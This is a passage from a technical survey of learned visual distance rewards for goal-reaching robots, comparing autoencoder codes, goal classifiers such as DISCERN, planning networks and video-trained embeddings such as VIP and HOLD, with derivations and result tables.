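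| Reward | Rope shaping, median distance from goal shape | Navigation to an object, success |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.54 | 33.0% |
| Autoencoder distance | 0.59 | 44.0% |
| Learned classifier | 0.27 | 77.8% |

The classifier beat both distances by a wide margin on each task, even though the rope images were clean and had a fixed background, which suits pixel comparison. Compressing the image did little to show which features of the examples mattered, such as the rope's shape but not its position on the table.

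### Small objects and unfamiliar scenes

The reconstruction term adds up errors over pixels, so it weights each object by its area and contrast, and encoding a small object may not reduce the total loss. *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* (2020) reimplemented RIG's VAE with a loss equal to the mean squared error per pixel plus 0.001 times the KL term. In the 64 by 64 greyscale scene with a 400-pixel arm and a 16-pixel puck, leaving the puck out of the reconstruction adds 16/4,096, or about 0.0039, to this loss. Encoding the puck's two coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about $2 \ln 10 \approx 4.6$ to the KL term, which is 0.0046 after weighting. The network therefore lowers its loss by dropping the puck. Dropping the arm would add up to 0.098, so the arm stays in the code.

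A different loss, a bigger puck or a stronger colour can make the autoencoder keep the puck's position in its code. The codes in RIG's experiments must have kept some information about that position, since the policy saw only codes and still pushed the puck close to its goal.

An object can also be included in the code but have too little effect on the distance. *ROLL* tested Skew-Fit, a successor of RIG that uses the same kind of reward and practises more on rarely seen scenes. When hurdles on the table made pushing harder, Skew-Fit's policy moved the arm to its place in the goal image but left the puck where it was. Plots across five tasks showed that code distance was only loosely related to the object's true distance when the VAE encoded the whole scene, which explained the failure.

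A separate problem is that a VAE gives arbitrary codes to unfamiliar scenes, and one of these may land next to the code of the goal. RIG keeps training its VAE for this reason. In a test without any images collected in advance, updating the VAE every 3,000 steps produced a good policy, far better than an untrained VAE did. The comparison shows that the VAE can learn alongside the policy, but not how much the updates add when the VAE has already learned from random actions, as it normally has in RIG.

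### One code per object

Most fixes separate the objects from the rest of the scene before measuring distance. *ROLL* first films the robot moving at random over an empty table. Only the robot moves in this film, so its pixels can be labelled without manual work and used to train a network that finds the robot. Once there are objects on the table, the method removes the static background and the robot, and a second VAE encodes what remains. The reward is the distance between these object codes, which tracked the true distance much more closely in all five tasks. The robot learned faster and achieved a better final result on four of them, while its final result on door opening was similar to Skew-Fit's.

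When the arm hides an object, there are no pixels to encode, so the method adds a network with memory that infers the object's position from earlier frames. With 85% of the puck's pixels deleted, the network's estimate was off by about 1 cm, compared with 3.1 cm for the object code alone. The approach needs a background that doesn't move.

With several objects, a single code has to represent all of them, and a reward based on that code depends on the robot moving them all into place at once. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) showed that this is hard even without cameras. A standard algorithm failed to rearrange any of three or four pucks when given their true coordinates in one long vector. The paper's method gives each object a "what" code for its appearance and a "where" code for its position. It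 pursues one object at a time, using the "what" code to find the object in the current image and rewarding a small distance between its current and goal "where" codes. If no object matches, the robot receives a fixed penalty.

With camera images, the method clearly beat RIG and Skew-Fit at rearranging pucks from random starting positions but fell well short of a learner with true coordinates. An earlier version followed the objects with a tracker instead of matching their appearance. The policy learned to exploit flaws in the tracker and collected high rewards unrelated to moving objects.

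*Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (Haramati, Daniel and Tamar, 2024) represents each image as a set of "particles", each with a position, a size and an appearance code. Its reward builds on the Chamfer distance, the average distance from each particle in one set to the nearest particle in the other, so it needs no list of which object is which. *myGym* (Vavrecka, Sokovnin and colleagues, 2020), a simulator for robot learning, lets users take the reward from VAE codes only if the scene has one object. For two or more, it measures the distance between object centres found by a segmentation network.

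Recent work still uses reconstruction codes to reach visual goals. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) trains a policy to reach goals in the code space of a VAE, as RIG did, and adds physical knowledge to make the sampled goals more realistic. *Hyper-GoalNet* (2025) keeps the Euclidean distance between codes but trains the encoder so that the distance to the goal image falls by a set margin at each step of a successful demonstration. It generates a policy from the resulting codes and does not use the distance as a reward.

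Recent reward models have moved further from RIG. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses pretrained vision models to predict the rewards that a simulator would calculate from the true state. *Dream2Reward* (2026) compares codes from a fixed encoder, but its goals are in words. It predicts the code that a successful move would lead to, and rewards the robot when the actual change in the code is similar in direction and size to the predicted change. Rewards learned from video may still respond to distractors instead of the task, according to *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026). It isolates the task-relevant part of the code and computes the reward from changes in that part over time.

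## Embeddings trained to tell goals apart or to recover actions

An autoencoder keeps whatever helps reconstruct the image, so it encodes a large robot arm but may omit a small puck. The alternative is to keep only the parts of the scene that the robot's actions affect, whatever their size. The distance between embeddings would then change when the puck moves but not when a shadow crosses the table.

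The two main ways to learn these embeddings are to train a classifier to infer the robot's goal from the final image and to train a network to recover the actions that led from one image to another.

### Guessing the goal from the final image

In *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, David Warde-Farley and colleagues at DeepMind trained a policy and its reward together. Their method, DISCERN, stores 1,024 past images and picks one as the goal $g$. The policy acts for $T$ steps and ends at an image $s_T$. A classifier then takes $s_T$ and a few candidate goals and predicts which one the policy received. The policy and the classifier are both trained to make this prediction correct.

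The objective comes from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For the goal and the final image it is

$$I(g;s_T) = H(g) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(g\,|\,s_T)\big],$$

where $H(g)$ is the uncertainty about the goal before the attempt. Nobody knows the true probability $p(g\,|\,s_T)$, since it depends on everything the policy might do, so the classifier's estimate $q(g\,|\,s_T)$ takes its place. The substitution changes the expectation by a known kind of term:

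$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(g\,|\,s_T)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(g\,|\,s_T)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big].$$

The last term is never negative. Dropping it therefore gives a lower bound,

$$I(g;s_T) \ge H(g) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(g\,|\,s_T)\big].$$

$H(g)$ depends on neither the classifier nor the policy, so both are trained to maximise $\mathbb{E}[\log q(g\,|\,s_T)]$. The classifier uses ordinary supervised learning, and the policy uses reinforcement learning with a reward at the last step.

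The classifier works through an embedding $e$ that gives every image a vector of length 1, so the product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. It compares the goal with $K$ decoys $d_1,\dots,d_K$ from the same store:

$$q(g\,|\,s_T) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, e(s_T)^\top e(g)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\, e(s_T)^\top e(g)\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big(\beta\, e(s_T)^\top e(d_k)\big)}.$$

Warde-Farley and colleagues used four decoys and set $\beta$ to $K+1$, which is 5. If the final image has a similarity of 0.9 to the goal and 0.1 to each decoy, the classifier gives the goal a probability of 93%. (Contrastive learning uses the same formula, and later methods apply it to the order of video frames or to the probability of reaching a goal.)

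The policy's reward is simpler:

$$r = \max\big(0,\ e(s_T)^\top e(g)\big).$$

This reward lies between 0 and 1 and, unlike $\log q$, doesn't depend on which decoys are drawn. But it also ignores whether the final image is more similar to the goal than to the decoys. If the final image had a similarity of 0.9 to all five candidates, the classifier would be guessing at random, yet the policy would still receive 0.9. Only the classifier's training counteracts this.

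### Why distractors drop out

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among fish. The policy can't control the fish, so their positions in the final image don't depend on which goal it received and can't help identify that goal. Encoding them in the embedding would only add noise to the similarities. The submarine's position becomes informative as soon as the policy steers even slightly differently for different goals.

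Hindsight relabelling weakens this argument a little. In a quarter of cases, DISCERN replaces the goal with one of the last three frames of the same attempt, for both the classifier and the policy. Fish hardly move in three frames, so in these cases their positions help the classifier pick out the goal from the decoys.

DISCERN nevertheless learned to match the submarine's position and ignore the fish. It reached a large fraction of the test goals in Seaquest and in Montezuma's Revenge, where success meant bringing the player's character to its goal position with an error of at most 10% of the playable area. Agents trained with three other rewards did not do so reliably in either game: pixel distance, the output of an adversarial network trained to tell real pairs of matching images from the policy's attempts, and distance in an embedding trained to reconstruct the same features that DISCERN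 used. All of them used the same policy architecture and relabelling.

Neither the learned reward nor the relabelling was enough alone. With relabelled goals only, the policy reached 12% of goals in Seaquest and 11.4% in Montezuma's Revenge, about as many as random play. With the learned reward only, it reached 11.4% and 8%.

Results were more mixed on simulated physics tasks, where DISCERN beat the alternatives on several tasks but not all. In one task, where a cart carries a hinged pole, Warde-Farley and colleagues found that DISCERN always matched the cart's position but not the pole's angle. The autoencoder reward matched both when the goal showed the pole hanging down. In another task, where a robotic finger can flick a freely spinning piece, DISCERN matched the finger but not the piece. No method had any real success with a simulated arm that had to handle a ball.

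A puck on a table is more like the spinning piece than the fish. The robot can move it, but only through contact, and an untrained policy rarely does. The puck's position then carries almost no information about the goal, so the embedding can leave it out. If it does, the reward does not train the policy to push. In practice, an embedding meant to capture what the agent can control captures only what the current policy already controls.

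Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this discounting visible in a very small model. They first showed that an ordinary distance reward is a special case of the same bound. If $q(g\,|\,s)$ is a bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$ centred on the current state, then

$$\log q(g\,|\,s) = -\frac{\lVert g-s\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const}.$$

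*Variational Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2023) fits RIG's reward into the same scheme, with the bell curve centred on the code of the current image. Choi and colleagues let training choose a separate width for each direction. They tested this on a point moving in a plane, with random gusts of wind along one axis. The learned width was 0.368 for the calm axis and 1.648 for the windy one. With the reward they derive from these widths, an error along the calm axis is penalised about 4.5 times as heavily as the same error along the windy one. Giving less weight to errors along the windy axis makes sense because practice can't remove the wind, but a puck that the robot hasn't yet learned to push would look just as unpredictable.

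One possible remedy is to reward the robot for any effect it has on objects. *Mutual Information-based State-Control for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2020) maximises the mutual information between the states the robot controls directly and the states that define the goal, such as an object's position. This encourages the robot to move the object anywhere, so the paper proposes also using DISCERN's objective to bring it to a particular place. But someone must first separate the two kinds of state, which is hard to do from a camera image.

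### Can the policy and the classifier agree on a private code?

Two networks that train together might settle on an arbitrary pairing of goals and final states. Suppose the policy always goes to place B when the goal image shows A, and to A when it shows B. The final image then identifies the goal perfectly, so the mutual information is as high as if the policy had gone to the place shown in the goal image.

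DISCERN's classifier prevents this swap because it embeds both images with the same network. When the policy ends at B, the similarity of B to itself is 1, the maximum, so the classifier can't rate A above B if B is among the decoys.

Preventing an embedding from leaving out part of the scene is much harder. Suppose the embedding records only the arm, which is equally likely to be in any of 100 positions. The classifier can then confuse a decoy with the goal only if both show the arm in the same position, which happens about 4% of the time with four random decoys. In the other 96% of cases, encoding the puck would add almost nothing to the classifier's accuracy. A policy that puts the arm in place and leaves the puck alone can therefore earn nearly the full reward, even though the classifier is nearly always right.

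Methods whose goals are arbitrary labels rather than images have less protection, since a label means whatever the policy does in response to it. Choi and colleagues trained a policy to move a point to a different region for each of 20 labels. The classifier identified more than 90% of labels correctly, but the boundaries between its regions were ragged because it had fitted the nearly random movements of the early policy. A reward with such boundaries can rise and fall several times along a short path. Limiting how sharply the classifier's output could change smoothed the boundaries and raised accuracy from 91% to 96%, but with 50 labels it lowered accuracy from 83% to 78%.

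DISCERN also doesn't train its classifier to rank the images on the way to a goal, only to identify which goal belongs to each final image. If the puck moves from 30 pixels away to 10, the objective doesn't require the similarity to rise. DISCERN doesn't need this ranking because it rewards only the last image and uses Q-learning to learn the steps before it. A robot that received the same similarity as a level reward at every step would depend on the untrained ranking.

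### Making the planner reproduce an expert

Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Planning Networks*, used the embedding distance during training to choose actions, and then corrected the embedding if the actions were wrong. Training needs a start image $s_0$, a goal image $g$ and the actions $a^*$ with which an expert got from one to the other. It proceeds as follows:

1. The encoder $e$ embeds both images, and a planner draws a random action sequence $a$.
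2. A learned world model predicts the embedding $\hat z_T(a)$ to which these actions would lead.
3. The planner changes the actions so as to bring that embedding closer to the goal's:

$$a \leftarrow a - \alpha\,\nabla_a \big\lVert \hat z_T(a) - e(g)\big\rVert^2.$$

4. After 40 such updates, the training loss compares the plan with the expert's actions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a^{(40)} - a^*\rVert^2.$$

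The error from the last step passes back through all 40 updates into the encoder and the world model. This training rewards a distance that leads to the expert's actions when it is reduced by small changes to a bad plan, and does not reward a small distance in itself. It therefore constrains the slope of the distance, which the training of DISCERN's classifier does not. However, it constrains the slope between the end points of worse and better plans, not strictly between successive states of one attempt.

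Srinivas and colleagues replaced the squared distance with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Without it, the planning error grew during training. After training, they could discard the planner and reward a new policy with $\exp(-\sigma d)$, where $d$ is the Huber distance between the embeddings of the current and goal images.

They tried this on a simulated three-jointed arm that had to reach places behind obstacles. For comparison, *Universal Planning Networks* also reports results from the same reinforcement learning when the rewards are distances from other encoders, all trained on the same demonstrations.

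| Source of the reward or policy | Success, fixed goal | Success, varying goals |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network predicting one action | 0% | 0.01% |
| Imitation network predicting a sequence | 0% | 4.72% |
| VAE | 20.23% | 24.67% |
| Universal planning network | 69.84% | 71.12% |
| The expert itself | 46.77% | 51.1% |

The two imitation networks had also learned to reproduce the expert's actions, but their embeddings gave useless rewards. So recovering actions isn't enough to produce a good distance. It seems to matter that the successful network had to find the actions by reducing that distance.

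The new policy could beat the expert because the expert often missed its goal. When it did, Srinivas and colleagues redrew the images with the goal where the arm had ended up, which turned the failure into a correct demonstration.

The learned distance also reflected obstacles. Places just below the arm's starting position had a larger embedding distance than some places above it that were physically further away. In a related test, a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk around obstacles learned well from a distance trained on a simple moving dot, but poorly from its true straight-line distance to the goal.

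In the result most relevant to the puck, Srinivas and colleagues trained the embedding on 20,000 random pokes of objects, then used it as the reward for teaching a simulated arm to push one object to a goal. The policy succeeded almost as often as one given a hand-designed reward and the objects' true positions. They suggest that the embedding captured the need to bring the hand to the object first, a step for which a distance based on the puck alone gives no signal.

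### Random actions as demonstrations

Expert demonstrations are hard to collect on a real robot. Yu and colleagues' distributional planning networks don't need them, because any sequence of actions, even a random one, is an optimal way to reach the state where it ends, as long as success means only being in that state at the last step. A robot moving at random without supervision can therefore keep producing correct demonstrations.

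The difficulty is that many sequences lead to the same place. An arm may pass a puck on the left or on the right, and a network trained on squared error would predict the average, which runs straight into the puck. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the planner a random starting point $z$, so that different draws could lead to different plans. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|a)}\big[\log p(a\,|\,s_0,s_T,z)\big] + 0.5\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\,|\,a)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

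During training, the network $q(z\,|\,a)$ produces a starting point from the actions the robot took. The planner updates it 20 times to reduce the embedding distance to $s_T$, and a decoder turns the result into actions. The first term of the loss penalises any difference between the decoded actions and the ones the robot took. The second keeps the starting points close to a standard normal distribution $p(z)$, from which the planner can draw when the robot's actions aren't available.

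The second stage keeps only the encoder and uses the reward $-\exp(d)$, where $d$ is the Huber distance between the embeddings of the current image and the goal image. The main comparison was with an inverse model, a network that embeds two images and predicts the actions between them without a planner. Yu and colleagues also tested a VAE and, on two tasks, pixel distance.

| Task | Planning network | Inverse model | VAE | Pixels |
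|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, simulated | within 0.05 cm | close, less accurate | close, less accurate | failed |
| Shaping a rope, simulated | about 0.05 cm | failed | failed | failed |
| Pushing two objects, simulated | close to 0 cm | moved only one | little progress | not run |
| Reaching, real arm | good | about equal | much worse | not run |
| Pushing a soft toy, real arm | reached the goal | halfway at best | not run | not run |

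The cause is clearest in the rope task. The distances from the inverse model and the VAE fell to about zero once the gripper was where the goal image showed it, even though the gripper hadn't touched the rope. The planning network's distance fell only when the rope had the right shape. On the real pushing task, the inverse model's distance to the goal was already small for early images, so the robot got a high reward for doing nothing.

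Part of the gap on the rope task may come from sequence length. The inverse model for that task predicted a single action between neighbouring frames, which it can do from the gripper's movement alone. Over several steps, the rope's shape also reflects where the gripper has been, so encoding the shape can help a network recover the actions. In the simulated pushing task, the inverse model did predict several actions and still performed worse, so the planner itself appears to help.

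The real-robot evidence is limited to two reaching tasks and one kind of pushing task, with three trials of each trained policy. Collecting the data took little time, though, with about 28 hours for 5,000 episodes of random reaching and about a day for the pushing data.

The distance still doesn't measure the number of steps. A random sequence may wander for most of its length before it arrives, and training doesn't penalize it for the detour. Yu and colleagues accept that their planner may reach a goal slowly, and use reinforcement learning to find a faster way.

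### Where these objectives went

Later work on mutual-information rewards has mostly concerned agents that practise skills without a user's goal. According to *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), goal-reaching is hard to use for learning such skills because someone has to choose the range of practice goals by hand and reinforcement learning struggles to assign credit over long attempts. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (2024) still bases the reward on a classifier that guesses the goal. If the classifier can't tell two goals apart, the skills learned for them overlap.

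Researchers still plan in embedding spaces in 2026. DINO-WM, one of the planners that Maes and colleagues tested, searches for actions whose predicted outcome has an embedding close to the goal's, much as a universal planning network does. But its encoder comes from general image pretraining, which involves no robot or actions. That may be why a misplaced hand still affected the embedding distance more than a misplaced object did when Sakib and colleagues tested such encoders.

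## Embeddings trained on the order of video frames

DISCERN and universal planning networks learn from a robot's own attempts or from recorded actions, which are slow to collect. Videos of people are plentiful, and although they contain no robot actions or rewards, their frames come in order. In a clip of someone pushing a cup across a table, each frame is usually closer to the finished state than the one before. If an encoder learns to recognise that progress in enough different scenes, the distance between its embeddings of the current image and a goal image might also fall as a robot pushes a puck towards its place in the goal image.

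### Two cameras and one pouring video

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained an encoder $f$ on three frames at a time: an anchor $x^a$, a positive $x^p$ and a negative $x^n$. The positive has to end up closer to the anchor than the negative does, by at least a margin $\alpha$:

$$\lVert f(x^a)-f(x^p)\rVert^2 + \alpha < \lVert f(x^a)-f(x^n)\rVert^2.$$

With one camera, the positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and the negative is a frame further away in time in the same video. An encoder can partly meet this training objective by tracking anything that changes gradually during the clip, including camera movement.

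With two cameras, the positive is the frame that the other camera recorded at the same instant, and the negative is from another moment of the same sequence. The anchor may look much more like the negative than like the positive, so viewpoint and background don't help the encoder. It has to use things that change over time in both views, such as the hand's position or the amount of liquid in the cup.

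Sermanet and colleagues tested the encoders by matching each frame of one pouring video to its nearest neighbour in another. The matches were off by an average of 18.8% of the segment's length with the two-camera encoder and 25.8% with the one-camera encoder. Matches based on features from ordinary image classification were off by 29.8%, which is no better than picking frames at random (28.1%).

The distance then served as the reward for a real robot arm learning to pour beads into a cup. The only demonstration was a video of a person pouring. At each time step, the reward compared the robot's current frame with the corresponding frame of the video. After ten rounds of ten attempts, the robot consistently poured most of the beads. It failed with the one-camera encoder, even though both encoders had learned from the same footage. That footage included about 20 minutes of robot arms handling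 cups, which proved important for matching the robot's movements to the person's.

Matching a video frame by frame also requires matching its pace. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning*, by Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2019), presents a way to align videos of different speeds. The method takes a frame in one video, finds the frame with the nearest embedding in a second video, and then finds that frame's nearest match in the first. Training penalises the encoder more the further this final match is from the original frame. Videos of a slow pour and a fast one can then be aligned at the moment the liquid starts to flow, without labels for that moment.

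*Wish You Were Here* (Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues, 2021) used a threshold on distance in such an embedding to reward relabelled attempts at four simulated tasks. The hardest was using two robot arms to plug in an audio cable. The embedding did almost as well as hand-designed features and better than VAE codes, but its encoder took the simulator's state measurements as input, not camera images. Cycle consistency also assumes that all the videos show the same task, so it isn't clear how it would work on a mixed collection.

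### Value-implicit pre-training

In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) aimed to train one encoder that gives usable rewards for any goal image, without robot footage. Their method, VIP, treats each clip as if the person in it were following a goal-conditioned policy. The last frame is the goal, and every earlier step gets a reward of −1. The person's actions weren't recorded, so the policy can't be learned. But the optimisation problem has a dual form whose unknown is the value function, and if transitions are deterministic, that form doesn't include the actions.

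The value of a frame $o$ is then minus the discounted number of steps to the goal $g$. Instead of training a separate network to predict this value, VIP reads it off the embedding $\phi$:

$$V(o,g) = -\lVert \phi(o)-\phi(g)\rVert.$$

Each training example is a random stretch of a clip, with first frame $o_0$, last frame $g$, and two neighbouring frames $o$ and $o'$ from in between. Writing $d$ for $-V$, the loss is

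$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(o_0,g)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\big(1+\gamma\,d(o',g)-d(o,g)\big)\Big].$$

(The paper's printed equation has the signs of the last two distances reversed. This form follows its pseudocode.)

The first term pulls the first frame towards the goal. The second compares neighbouring frames. If $o'$ is one step nearer to the goal than $o$, the exponent is zero when $d(o,g) = 1+\gamma\,d(o',g)$, as it should be. With VIP's $\gamma$ of 0.98, frames one and two steps from the goal should therefore have distances of 1 and 1.98. If the encoder gave both frames a distance of 1, the exponent would be 0.98, and the pair would weigh about 2.7 times as much in the average as a correct pair. Training would then move the earlier frame farther from the goal.

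Ma and colleagues call this implicit time contrast. A time-contrastive network explicitly pulls together frames that are close in time and pushes apart frames that are not. VIP does almost the opposite, pulling together the two frames furthest apart in time. The middle frames spread out because each has to be about one step further from the goal than its successor, although nothing in the loss directly pushes them away from the goal. If the embedding distance equals the true optimal value, the distance to the goal falls at every step of an optimal path.

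However, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *TimeRewarder* that the loss has no minimum. Multiplying all the correct distances for a clip of $N$ steps by $c$ makes the loss $1 - c\,\gamma^N$, which keeps falling as $c$ grows. For 50 steps, doubling every distance lowers the loss by about 0.36. Scaling all distances equally doesn't change which frame is closest. When training worked, Liu and colleagues saw it settle near a scaled version of the correct distances, but the loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

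The training video came from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person recordings of everyday activities. VIP used about 72,000 short clips with 4.3 million frames in total.

### VIP and R3M as rewards

Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained R3M, the same kind of network, on Ego4D with one-camera time contrast, a loss that ties the embedding to captions of the clips, and a penalty that keeps the embedding sparse. They built R3M to supply a policy's visual input, and it works at least as well as VIP for that purpose. Across 12 simulated imitation tasks, policies succeeded 55.9% of the time with R3M and 53.6% with VIP.

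The two embeddings performed very differently as rewards. Ma and colleagues tested them in a simulated kitchen on 12 tasks, such as opening a microwave, each seen from three cameras. The reward at each step was the decrease in distance to a goal image. A planner tried out candidate action sequences in the simulator itself, so forecasting errors could not affect the results. With VIP's distance, it solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it could try more candidates. With R3M and an image-classification network, more candidates often made the results worse, because a stronger search also finds more states whose measured distance to the goal is misleadingly small. Other encoders trained on Ego4D also did poorly, so the choice of video doesn't explain VIP's advantage.

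Reinforcement learning with VIP's reward succeeded 40% of the time. With the same encoder and a reward only for true success, it solved nothing.

Ma and colleagues collected about 20 demonstrations per task on a real robot arm and trained policies in two ways. Plain imitation weights every recorded action equally, while weighted imitation multiplies each action's weight by $\exp(\tau R)$, where $R$ is the decrease in embedding distance after the action and $\tau$ sets how strongly $R$ affects the weight.

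| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, plain | R3M, weighted | R3M, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The two columns in each pair differ only in the weighting, so the gain comes from the reward. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the gaps on the last two tasks are too large to be luck. Pre-training on videos of people also mattered. When Ma and colleagues trained VIP from scratch on the robot demonstrations alone, every policy failed, and the arm's safety check stopped most runs.

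The real-robot test is less demanding than it looks because the policy never explores. It only reweights actions that a person had demonstrated, and only the drawer data included failures, so the policy has little chance to encounter scenes where the distance is wrong.

### Distances from short clips of people

Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, did let the robot explore. They learned distances from about 220,000 clips, four seconds long on average, in which people do things like push a computer mouse from left to right. Their method, HOLD, comes in two versions. One is a step-count regression, which takes the current frame and a later frame and minimises

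$$\sum_{t,\delta}\big(d(s_t,s_{t+\delta})-\delta\big)^2.$$

The other uses one-camera time contrast and takes the Euclidean distance between embeddings. Both turn the distance into a level reward:

$$r = -\max\big(0,\ d(s',g)-d(g,g)\big)/T.$$

The reward subtracts $d(g,g)$ because the network can predict a positive distance from the goal image to itself, though that distance should be zero. This happens because people often finish the task and then hold still until the clip ends, so the training data include nearly identical frames labelled as many steps apart. Suppose the network predicts 6 steps from the goal image to itself and 24 from the current image. With $T$ = 45, the reward for the current image is $-(24-6)/45 = -0.4$. Without the subtraction, the robot would still be penalized after reaching the goal. The maximum with zero ensures that no other image gets a higher reward than the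 goal, even if the network predicts only 4 steps from that image.

The constant $T$ keeps the learned reward small compared with the reward of 1 for actual success, which Alakuijala and colleagues added in most experiments. A simulated arm learned quickly with both rewards. With the success reward alone, it needed 10 times as many samples to match the contrastive version at pushing a puck, and over 18 times as many at opening a drawer. HOLD also beat rewards based on R3M and on time-contrastive networks. The time-contrastive rewards did badly even with human videos filmed to resemble the robot's task, because small differences in starting position, cropping or speed disrupted the frame-by-frame comparison. Combining pixel distance with the success reward helped the arm learn to push somewhat faster, but didn't reliably teach it to open the drawer.

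Without the success reward, the policy again moved the arm to its position in the goal image and ignored the puck. In the drawer task, it also just matched the arm's position until Alakuijala and colleagues split the task in two by adding a goal image of the gripper in the handle. The learned reward and a single goal image were enough only for closing a drawer, one of the easiest tasks.

Training on the order of frames does little to prevent an embedding from tracking the hand instead of the object. In nearly every clip of a person pushing something, the hand moves steadily along with the object, so the hand's position alone predicts fairly well how much time separates two frames.

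### Spills, speeds and failed attempts

The distance $\lVert\phi(o)-\phi(g)\rVert$ is the same in both directions, so VIP can't represent that picking up spilled beads takes longer than spilling them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it didn't hurt their results, though their tasks were mostly reversible. HOLD's regression takes its two images in order, so its output can differ between the two directions. But its training pairs always run forward in time, and few clips show anyone gathering up a spill, so it has little data for estimating how long that takes. On the pushing task, HOLD's symmetric contrastive version worked better than the regression.

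Robots also move at different speeds from people. Alakuijala and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a reward mainly needs to rank states correctly, and halving the speed of every movement doesn't change the ranking. The argument fails if the robot is slow at only some things. Suppose that in one scene a person needs half a second to move their hand behind a puck and one second to push it to the goal. In a second scene, their hand is already behind the puck, but the push takes two seconds. The first scene is closer to the goal for the person, who needs 1.5 seconds instead of two. A robot that pushes equally fast but takes four seconds to move around the puck needs five seconds in the first scene and two in the second, so a distance learned from people would rank the scenes in the wrong order for the robot.

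The most serious objection is that much of the evidence that these distances measure progress consists of curves that fall smoothly along successful videos. In Ma and colleagues' robot demonstrations, for example, VIP's distance rose on 24% of steps, compared with 32% for R3M. But a robot mostly fails while it is learning, and an expert's video doesn't show how the distance behaves during failed attempts. Alakuijala and colleagues also found that scores on unseen human clips didn't predict how well their models would train a robot. The contrastive model they chose for the robot experiments ordered frames less accurately than any other they tested, yet it beat the regression model on the pushing task.

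Liu and colleagues trained VIP on 100 expert videos of each of ten simulated tasks, then used it to estimate progress in attempts by a robot that was still learning. In one attempt, the gripper made the motion of opening a window without touching the handle, and VIP's progress estimate still rose.

Liu and colleagues' own method also learns from the order of frames, but it trains on pairs in both forward and backward order. A network sees frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames and predicts $(v-u)/(T-1)$, which is negative if the pair runs backwards. The reward is the prediction for two consecutive frames, so the method needs no goal image. The backward pairs give the network examples of lost progress, which successful videos otherwise lack. When Liu and colleagues removed these pairs, performance dropped sharply on two tasks with many failed grasps. The full method outperformed VIP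 on all ten tasks, whichever of two visual networks VIP used.

These results show the limits of learning from people alone. On three tasks, using either 20 videos of people or a single simulated robot demonstration gave low success rates. Using both worked much better. All these policies also received a reward for actually completing the task. Without it, the robot completed parts of the tasks but never a whole one within 200,000 steps.

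Papers from 2026 still compare their methods with VIP but build the reward differently. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) notes that most rewards learned from video demonstrations estimate the number of frames to the goal, and instead learns from predicted motion in first-person video of people. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) replaces the separate video-trained encoder with the visual encoder of the robot's own policy. It compares the current image with the final frames of successful demonstrations, which the robot's trainers have already collected.

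## Predicting the number of steps between two images

A distance learned from videos of people reflects how fast people move. A robot can instead learn the distance from its own attempts, by counting the time steps between the images it recorded. Two states are then close if the robot gets from one to the other in few steps, no matter how different they look.

In the 64 by 64 pixel example, a misplaced arm added 800 to the pixel error and a misplaced puck added 32. Suppose the robot needs 5 steps to put its arm back, but 30 steps to go around the puck and push it into place. The puck then counts six times as much as the arm when distance is measured in steps, instead of one twenty-fifth as much when it is measured in pixel error.

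A passing shadow doesn't change how many steps the robot needs, so encoding it doesn't usually help a network predict that number. Anything that changes steadily during an episode is an exception. For example, a network could predict elapsed steps very well from a clock on the wall.

### A distance that belongs to a policy

Hartikainen and colleagues turned this idea into a reward, as they describe in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019). Their method, DDL, defines the distance from state $s$ to state $s'$ as the average number of steps that a policy $\pi$ took from one to the other, counting only episodes that visited both:

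$$d^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=i}^{j-1}\gamma^{t-i}\,c(s_t,s_{t+1})\ \Big|\ s_i=s,\ s_j=s',\ j\ge i\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode, $i$ and $j$ are the times at which the two states occur in it, and $c$ is the cost of one step. Hartikainen and colleagues set both $c$ and $\gamma$ to 1, so the sum is $j-i$.

Unlike Euclidean distance, the predicted number of steps doesn't always satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third state can't be shorter than the direct distance.

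A network learns to predict the gap between two images from the same episode of $T$ steps, much as HOLD did with clips of people. Training minimises

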